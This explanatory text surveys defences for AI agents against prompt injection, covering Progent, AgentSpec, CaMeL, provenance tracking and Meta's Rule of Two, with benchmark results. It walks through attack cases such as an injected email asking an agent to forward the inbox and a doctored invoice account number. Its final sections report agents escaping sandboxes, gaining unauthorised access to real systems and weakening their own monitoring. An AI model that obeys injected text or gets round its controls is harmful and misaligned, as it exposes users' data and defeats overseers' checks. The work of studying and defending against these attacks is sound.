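A sandbox limits where a command can reach but places few limits on what it does there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a related gap in ordinary access controls, where a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. Railway's system accepted PocketOS's valid token.

Permission rules address this by checking each action. An agent acts through "tool calls", each naming a tool and the values to use, such as a recipient and a message. Ordinary code can compare each call with a list of rules and get the same result every time, without interpreting what the model meant.

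Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that blocks every call unless a rule allows it. One of their rules, put into words, is:

*Allow a Slack message only if the recipient is "alice".*

In the main example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The email asks it to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. A language model then proposes rules that let the agent read recent emails, look up the account name and post to Slack. When the agent learns that the account name is "alice", the system narrows the posting rule to allow posts only to that account.

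One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to do this, but no rule allows it to send email, so the code blocks the call and returns an error message. The agent then posts the summary.

The model that proposes new rules also reads the attacker's email, which might lead it to propose allowing the forwarding. Progent therefore passes each proposal to a solver, a program that can prove whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones blocked. If they do, somebody must approve the change, unless the user has set the system to accept or refuse all such expansions. Other changes take effect automatically. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, only 6% of the updates were expansions.

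### How well Progent's rules worked

The following results are for an agent running GPT-4o on AgentDojo:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| Initial rules, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updated rules, all expansions accepted | 1.0% |
| Updated rules, with human review | 0% |

On a second benchmark, ASB, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. With these rules, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both benchmarks.

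Most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the initial rules, which the model wrote before it read anything untrusted. The 1.0% result does not test the solver's guarantee, because the researchers accepted every expansion to imitate a careless user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent relies on a language model to ignore malicious instructions when it updates the rules. This criticism apparently concerns a version without the solver, but it also applies to the current version when a user accepts every expansion.

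The 0% result depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer has strong security awareness and would never approve payments to unrestricted recipients or add an attacker's address. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that many users would do worse. Refusing all expansions requires no reviewer, and it gave the best security of the automatic settings. But in the example with the emailed task list, the agent could not have done anything after finding the list.

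GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are harder to hijack. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent, far fewer than with GPT-4o. Progent's rules cut that to 0.5%, a reduction of more than 90%.

An attack can still succeed if it uses only permitted calls. In most of the failures on ASB, the attacker's tool had a name and description very similar to a legitimate tool's. Shi's group also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different real hotel, because the user asked to book a hotel and no rule about tools can identify the wrong choice. Such rules also can't prevent an agent from giving the user a false summary.

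### Rules that block only listed dangers

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses the opposite default, in which the agent may do anything unless a rule intervenes. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. In one example, the event is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other rules stop the agent outright.

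This default blocks less legitimate work than Progent's, but it protects only against dangers someone has foreseen. PocketOS's written rule about git commands had the same limitation.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 25 types of risky instructions and report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the requested fault.

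Flagged programs were sent to a person for inspection rather than blocked. The researchers inspected the code themselves, and did so carefully, so the result shows how well the rules identify risky programs, not how often a busy developer would stop them. The researchers had also written the rules from descriptions of the same risks. In a stricter test, a language model wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, and those rules caught 87% of the risky programs in the remaining cases.

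Wang's group also measured how much rules reduced the usefulness of a robot agent that does household tasks. Without rules, the robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, such as tasks that break things. With rules, it completed none in any of the ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, so it lost about one in 13 of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed. One rule stopped the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet. This rule protects a laptop, but it would also stop the robot from watering a plant missing from the list.

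### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Under Progent, an email can still lead to new permissions if someone approves them. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), prevents this. *Learning to Inject* (2026) explains that an agent of this type fixes its sequence of actions before it reads untrusted data, so an injected instruction cannot add a step.

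*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the general design, known as plan-then-execute. Suppose that a user asks an agent to email their accountant the total from their builder's latest invoice:

1. A planner, which sees only the user's request, writes the plan: find the builder's latest invoice, extract the total, and send it to the accountant's address in the user's contacts.
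2. The system fixes the plan, and the agent opens the builder's email. An attacker has hidden a line in it that tells the agent to forward the entire inbox to a stranger.
3. The model may obey the line and request the forwarding. A monitor outside the model compares the request with the plan, finds no such step and denies it.
4. The agent sends the total to the accountant.

The protection would work just as well if the malicious line were in an unfamiliar language or looked like part of the invoice, because it does not depend on recognising the line.

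A fixed plan makes an agent less flexible. It cannot handle the task in Progent's example, where the user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, because the planner would have to read the email to know the steps. Much programming work is similar, since an agent runs a test, reads the error message and then decides what to do next, and the message may come from code that a stranger wrote. *Learning to Inject* describes this loss of flexibility as a serious drawback in practice. Shi and colleagues add that CaMeL affects how well agents complete their tasks and requires developers to change the agent's internal structure, whereas Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools.

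### False values and biased judgements

Even when an agent follows its plan exactly, an attacker may control the values it uses. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a bank account number. If the user asks the agent to pay the builder's invoice, the plan includes a payment, and an attacker can redirect the money by changing the account number on the invoice. The altered invoice doesn't have to contain any instructions. In the accountant example, the attacker could change the total in the same way.

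One remedy is to record where each value came from and have the monitor check that as well. It could then block any payment to an account number that the agent had read in an email. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes similar tracking for secrets, in which the system marks private data when the agent reads it and blocks any call that would send it to an unauthorised destination. These checks also make the agent somewhat less useful, because genuine invoices arrive by email too. Somebody must keep a list of known accounts or approve each new one.

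The planner may also be less isolated than it seems, because it needs descriptions of the available tools. *SPA* warns that a malicious description can steer the plan before the agent has read any outside data. A company that lets its agents use other people's tools therefore has to vet the descriptions of those tools.

Tracking values does not stop an attacker from influencing the agent's judgement. An agent that chooses a supplier must read what the suppliers write, and a misleading page can change its choice without giving a command or supplying a forbidden value. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* sets the goal that a decision should depend only on the relevant content of such data. Ordinary code cannot enforce this goal, because deciding what is relevant requires the same kind of judgement that the attacker is trying to influence.

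### The Rule of Two as elimination

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) avoids the need to detect malicious text by removing one of the conditions that make it dangerous. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these capabilities in a session:

- processing untrustworthy input, such as email from strangers
- access to private data or sensitive systems
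- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that can read mail from anyone, access private data and send mail to anyone. An attacker can send it a spam message with instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and send them back. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, running it without access to real private data, or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients.

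Preventing an assistant from writing to strangers counts as elimination in the hierarchy of controls, because an attacker then has no way to receive the inbox's contents by email. But an assistant that ignores mail from strangers will miss a new customer's enquiry, and one that cannot write to strangers cannot answer it.

Meta relaxes the rule in two ways. An agent can switch from one pair of capabilities to another during a session, for example by researching on the internet and then losing its outside connection before it opens internal systems. An agent can also have all three capabilities if its actions are supervised, through human approval or another reliable check. This second exception replaces elimination with a permission prompt, and Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly and that human approval fits poorly with agents that work in the background.

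The Rule of Two covers prompt injection, and Meta states that it is not sufficient against an agent's own mistakes. The PocketOS deletion, for example, involved no attacker. An agent that reads only trusted material but can change production systems satisfies the rule, and Meta includes an internal coding agent of this kind among its examples. Such an agent would still need narrow permissions to prevent an accident like the one at PocketOS.

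### How agents differ from machines behind guards

These software limits, like a guardrail, keep working when nobody is paying attention. But a wrong setting in a sandbox is often harder to notice than a missing guardrail, because the sandbox looks the same as one that works.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe security tests in which Claude agents were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. The agents treated real systems as part of the exercise and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic found these incidents only when it later reviewed its records. Routinely trying to reach an outside website from the test machines could have revealed the error, much as a daily test reveals a failed interlock on a radiotherapy machine.

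Agents also differ from saw blades in that an agent that meets a block may look for another route to its goal. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. Lu and Bengio also describe tests at OpenAI in which agents reached the internet through the service that supplied their software packages. The service needed some internet access to work, and the agents found a previously unknown flaw in it. Factory guards have to resist tampering by workers, but an agent, as the source of the hazard, may also tamper with its own controls.

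OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, which is a reason to set limits that agents can't change. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, used a sandbox with limits of this kind. Once a session starts, the agent has no command for loosening them, and every program it starts inherits them. Gore's package of controls passed his 23 tests after an adjustment to the scoring, but the tests checked only whether each control worked at a basic level, not whether it would withstand a determined attack.

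Claude Code's sandbox is less strict than Cowork's original design, because a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the limits. Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command without those limits. Cowork's original design had no component that could exempt a command, which made it similar to the independent interlocks on the repaired Therac-25.

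Developers can also reduce the risk of a hidden flaw by using established components. In Anthropic's products, the standard isolation software, which had already withstood years of attacks on other systems, did not fail. The network filter that leaked files from Cowork was Anthropic's own code.
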